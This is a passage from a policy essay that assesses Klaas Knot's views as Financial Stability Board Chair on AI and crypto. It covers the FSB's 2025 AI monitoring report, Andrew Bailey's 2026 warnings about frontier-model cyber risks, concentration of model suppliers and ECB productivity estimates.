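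In June 2025 he told the Group of Thirty, a body of senior figures from finance and academia, that "we do not pick winners". This neutrality also suited his organisation, whose members disagreed about how to regulate AI. The EU had decided that AI needed its own law, while other members relied on existing rules or guidance. They would have found it hard to agree on new global standards.

However, the FSB acted before it considered crypto a systemic risk. Its framework was almost two years old when Knot said in his farewell speech in Madrid that the FSB had long held that crypto did not yet pose such a risk, but that "we may be approaching a tipping point". New exchange-traded funds had made crypto easier for ordinary people to buy, and stablecoin issuers had become substantial holders of US government debt. If the issuers had to sell that debt quickly to repay customers, they could disrupt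 markets far outside crypto.

The FSB also issued the framework before it had good data. Four months later, Knot (2023) was still stressing the need for the right data to understand crypto's risks in *Introductory remarks IMF statistical forum*.

Knot's favourite precedent, Facebook's Libra, is also a reason not to wait. Facebook announced the stablecoin in 2019 but never launched it. In *Remarks for the 93rd G30 Plenary*, a talk to the Group of Thirty, Knot (2025) recalled that the announcement alone set off a strong response from regulators around the world, because so many people in so many countries might have adopted the coin so quickly. AI tools did spread that fast. By December 2025, some had 800 million weekly users, according to the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board (2025), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. The comparison is imperfect because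 people don't keep their savings in a chatbot, but Knot used Libra to illustrate how quickly and easily a new technology can spread across borders, and AI tools have spread in the same way.

Delay is most harmful with suppliers, because the principle of "same activity, same risk, same regulation" does not cover companies that only train models. The FSB issued a toolkit for managing suppliers in 2023, but it mostly helps financial firms check their own suppliers and helps authorities identify the ones on which the whole system depends. Banks build their systems around particular models, and the FSB noted that switching can then be expensive. If authorities wait for proof that a supplier has become critical, banks may no longer be able to leave it easily.

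Still, early standards for AI might have achieved little. In October 2024, more than a year after the framework came out, Knot reported that many crypto firms were operating without comprehensive regulation or breaking the rules that applied to them. Some countries had not finished implementing the bank capital reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. Standards written in 2023 might also have focused on model developers and missed the chips and cloud services that models depend on.

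The FSB took a middle course with cyber-attacks and other operational failures. It spent the same years designing FIRE, a common format in which firms can report such incidents to authorities in different countries, and delivered it in April 2025. It could have designed a similar format for banks to report which AI models they use, who supplies them and what would stop working without them. That would have given supervisors the data they said they lacked, without requiring anyone to decide whether AI needs new rules.

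## How has his assessment held up since he left office?

Knot left the FSB before it had finished the study of AI monitoring that he had promised the G20. South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, had asked for the study. The FSB published it as *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* on 10 October 2025, three months after Andrew Bailey succeeded Knot as Chair.

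### What supervisors could and couldn't measure

The FSB surveyed its members early in 2025 and received 28 replies, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected some data on how widely financial firms use AI, mostly through questionnaires. But fewer than half did so every year, and none more often. Firms were also inconsistent in how they classified models they had bought and then adapted, with some reporting them as third-party models and others as their own.

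The FSB proposed a long list of indicators. Some, such as the number of critical services that depend on one supplier, measure a vulnerability directly. Others are proxies, such as AI patents, job advertisements and technology spending. Proxies are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence of whether a firm uses AI for anything important.

| Vulnerability | What authorities could count | What they still struggle to measure |
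|---|---|---|
| Third-party dependency and concentration | Critical AI services that rest on one supplier; the cost and time of switching | Which services are critical, and how replaceable they are |
| Herding | Firms using each pre-trained model; how much autonomy trading models have | Whether AI makes markets move together |
| Cyber risk | AI-related attacks on financial firms and their suppliers | Which incidents involved AI |
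| Model risk | AI's share of firms' models; problems that supervisors find; how many decisions firms automate | How accurate a language model's answers are; whether a system is misaligned |

The biggest gap is in measuring herding. The FSB had warned about herding in 2017, but eight years later it still had no direct measure, such as stress-test results. One method it mentioned is to study outages of AI services. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, whose working paper the FSB cited, found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Outages usually have nothing to do with company news, so these changes suggest that some investors were relying on the chatbot, but they don't show that those investors were all trading in the same direction.

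In a case study, the FSB divided the generative AI supply chain into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. Chips were still the most concentrated layer, while competition among models was harder to judge. In July 2025 six of the 25 highest-ranked language models on a popular leaderboard had open-source licences, which gave banks an alternative to renting a model. But the big cloud companies were also selling models tuned to their own servers, and the FSB warned that their prices and conditions might discourage customers from using competitors' products.

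Authorities had made more progress in monitoring reliance on suppliers than any other AI vulnerability, but most only asked firms how much of their AI came from outside. A few tried to find out which services were critical, usually by relying on the firm's own opinion, and the FSB saw little evidence that anyone was examining in depth how easily firms could switch suppliers. Almost a year after Knot presented the FSB's first request to the G20, which was to fill the gaps in the data, supervisors had a good list of indicators but had collected little data on them.

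### Bailey's change of tone

Bailey's first letter on AI was close to Knot's view. Introducing the monitoring report on 8 October 2025, he wrote that AI was making finance more innovative and efficient but was also "amplifying specific vulnerabilities", among them cyber-attacks, reliance on outside suppliers and the way firms govern their models (Bailey and FSB, 2025). He promised to "foster innovation while safeguarding global financial stability". He didn't mention herding, which Knot had also dropped by the time of his Madrid speech.

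In the same letter, Bailey announced that the FSB would shift its focus from developing policy to checking whether countries carried out the reforms they had already agreed. This made it less likely that the FSB would write a rulebook for AI like the one it wrote for crypto under Knot.

AI then moved down the list. In April 2026, the Financial Stability Board said Bailey most wanted authorities to watch government bonds, asset valuations and private credit. But that same month, as governor of the Bank of England, he warned of major cybersecurity risks from Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. In May, the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models available. According to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026),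 they judged that these models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", faster and at lower cost.

Bailey took this concern to the G20 in a letter dated 28 August, which the FSB published on 31 August. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* described the letter's focus on AI as a departure from his previous two letters. He wrote that frontier AI might "alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" (FSB, 2026; Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*) and that this could undermine confidence across the whole system.

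Suppose a bank takes ten days to fix a newly discovered flaw in its software. The bank is safe if criminals need a month to work out how to exploit the flaw, but if an AI model can do it in a day, the bank is exposed for nine days. If an attack that used to cost €50,000 now costs €500, criminals can also afford to try it on every small bank in the country.

In Madrid, Knot had said the danger lay in "the speed and scale of adoption", and had given cyber-attacks as an example. Bailey also spoke of speed and scale, but he was describing the attackers. Criminals can use AI to harm a bank that adopts it slowly or not at all, so caution among banks is no longer much protection.

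Knot had mostly wanted financial authorities to collect data and check their rules. Bailey also called on governments to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of AI models "as a priority" (FSB, 2026), which Knot's letters had not done. Developers could, for example, give banks and software makers early access to a powerful model so that they can repair flaws before criminals get hold of it. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey thought many countries had no systems for managing the deployment of advanced models. Bailey added that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

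Among other things, he advised financial firms to make sure they could rebuild critical systems "from bare metal", meaning on empty machines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). The FSB promised only to look at what it could do within its mandate, which gives it no authority over AI developers.

Knot could have discussed the cyber threat when he spoke in Moldova. He had already talked about cyber-attacks in 2019 and 2021, and the FSB's AI report covered hacking by language models four months after the Moldova speech. He couldn't have known in 2024 how fast the models' hacking abilities would improve, although he had warned that the models of the day might soon look primitive. Bailey's argument also rests partly on Knot's oldest worry, that so many firms depend on the same few suppliers. Bailey gave this as one reason to expect an attack to disrupt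 the whole system.

No statement by Knot on AI since July 2025 has come to light, though he may have made some. When he campaigned for the ECB presidency in November 2026, The Irish Times' *ECB contender Klaas Knot ‘will not hesitate’ to act* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Klaas Knot Says ECB Could Design a New Tool* (2026) reported on how he would handle a debt crisis. The statements left to test are therefore those he made in 2024.

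### Three or four models

Knot thought that the many applications of generative AI rested on perhaps three or four models. The best figures on this concentration come from the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority surveys that the FSB used in its case study. The three AI model suppliers that British financial firms named most often accounted for 18% of answers in 2022 and 44% in 2024. The top three cloud providers had about three quarters of cloud usage.

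The true figure for generative AI is probably higher than 44%. The survey covered AI of every kind, and foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up only 17% of the uses. The FSB thinks generative AI is more concentrated than other AI. A firm might also name the company that sold it an application when the model inside came from someone else. Still, the 44% figure at face value suggests that Knot exaggerated, since most answers named other suppliers, and nobody has shown that three or four models supply nearly all generative AI. Knot was right about the direction, and he made his claim before the 2024 figures came out that November.

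The stakes have risen since then. Nearly nine in ten of the large banks that the ECB supervises now use generative AI, according to *ECB's Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the foreword to the ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, ECB Vice-President Boris Vujčić warned of heavy reliance on "a small cluster of third-party providers". Firms can use generative AI without depending on it, though. In the British survey, they rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material.

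In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models, including in Europe. Access returned only in July, after the EU had held talks with Washington. In 2021 Knot had imagined a cloud provider stopping because of a cyber-attack or insolvency. This suspension resulted from a foreign government's decision, and such a decision could in principle affect several American suppliers at once. Having three suppliers instead of one doesn't help much if all three are subject to the same order. The harm to a bank also depends on how easily it can switch to another model, which few supervisors were measuring.

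### The existing rules

Knot said that supervisors already had suitable frameworks, but he presented them only as a place to start and warned against complacency. Most of what supervisors have done since supports him. The authorities that the FSB interviewed for its 2025 report preferred rules that apply to any technology, and planned to rely on existing rules unless AI-specific ones became necessary. The FSB based its case study on the supplier toolkit it had published in 2023.

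Even the advice that followed the alarm of 2026 was mostly familiar. Gore-Langton (2026), in *DNB warns AI, cyberattacks and debt could rock financial system*, reported that in November DNB told banks, insurers and pension funds to keep investing in cyber protection and back-up systems, and to hold regular crisis drills with sectors such as energy and telecoms. A supervisor can ask for all of this under firms' ordinary duty to run a sound business.

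However, a preference for existing rules doesn't show that they work, and the FSB didn't test them in its 2025 report. Authorities told the FSB that they had trouble monitoring AI suppliers outside financial regulation. Some also found it hard to assess opaque models under rules written for technology in general. Banks often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, so they may have no supplier from which they can demand information or fixes.

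Existing frameworks help only where countries apply them. Bailey said in October 2025 that the Basel III bank reforms were still incomplete and that few countries had finalised their rules for global stablecoins.

Knot's claim has therefore held up well for banks and badly for the companies that build the models. A bank supervisor can insist on better back-ups but can't decide when a developer releases a model that is good at breaking into banks. Knot could already see this limit, since he had asked in 2021 whether big technology companies needed supervision. In 2024 he could reasonably treat that question as one about outages, but by August 2026 it was also about what the models enable criminals to do.

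### Innovation in Europe

Knot did not quantify the gain when he called for "a slightly more American attitude", but the ECB has since estimated it. On 4 December 2026 Vujčić presented staff estimates that fast and broad adoption of AI could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the euro area over the next decade. Slower adoption would add roughly half as much.

Productivity would be about 3–4% higher after ten years with fast adoption, and 1.5–2% higher with slow adoption. If people work the same hours in both cases, the difference adds up to about 8–11% of one year's output over the decade. If a financial crisis costs 20% of a year's output, fast adoption would have to make such a crisis 40 to 55 percentage points more likely over the decade to cancel out the gain. A crisis can do lasting damage, and the people it hurts may not be the ones who gained, but the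 estimate clearly helps Knot's case.

Knot's assessment is still a forecast. In *The transformative power of AI*, Lagarde (2025) found in November 2025 that AI's overall effect was "still barely visible in the data". Three months later she told the European Parliament that AI was increasing productivity but had not yet caused a wave of layoffs, according to Reuters' *ECB sees no wave of AI-led layoffs yet, Lagarde says* (2026). The job disruption Knot expected had not arrived by then, though he had set no date for it.

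Knot's argument is weaker where it links slow adoption to too much regulation. According to Vujčić, more than half of people in the euro area now use AI at work, double the share in 2024, and they typically report saving about three hours a week. Europeans took up AI quickly under the existing rules. They are much further behind in building it, and looser rules for banks would do little to change that. Stanciuc reported that Europe hosts less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing capacity, compared with about 75% in the United States and 15% in China.

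This also creates a conflict between two things Knot wanted. If European banks adopt AI faster, they will mostly adopt American models on American servers, which deepens the dependency he warned about. According to EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026), Vujčić wanted Europe to build its own computing power, chips and skills while continuing to adopt technology from elsewhere. But chip factories and data centres take years to build, and Europe's dependency will grow in the meantime.

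### A boom that finance pays for

In Moldova, Knot mainly discussed the financial risks of banks and traders using AI. By late 2026, central banks were also worried about AI as an investment. On 24 November DNB warned of AI-driven cyber-attacks, a possible AI bubble and the small number of cybersecurity companies that protect financial institutions. Its President, Olaf Sleijpen, saw the main systemic risk in a "potentially dangerous confluence of shocks", at a time when governments have less money to respond.

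DNB put Dutch investment exposure to the AI build-out at about €13.5 billion, which it considered relatively limited. It was concerned that investors had borrowed to buy these assets and held them through complex structures, so losses could spread in ways that are hard to predict. If a fund puts up €20 million and borrows €80 million to buy AI shares, it loses all its own money when the shares fall by a fifth, and its lenders bear any further losses.

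The ECB found that the share prices of AI companies depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations", and that circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to judge. If a cloud company invests €5 billion in an AI developer, which spends it renting the cloud company's servers, the cloud company reports €5 billion in sales that it paid for itself. The ECB didn't expect a fall in AI asset prices to cause banks large direct losses, but warned that losses could reach them through investment funds and other non-banks.

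The FSB had also been slow to take up AI's wider economic effects. It mentioned them briefly in 2024 and left them out of the 2025 monitoring report because their implications for financial stability "remain unclear". Knot, however, devoted far more of his letters to borrowing by non-banks than to AI. If an AI crash spreads through the financial system, his warnings about that borrowing may prove more useful than anything he wrote about AI.

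DNB has also kept Knot's view of innovation. In the same statement as its warning, it called for closer ties between the EU's banking and investment markets, so that European companies could make more of opportunities such as AI.
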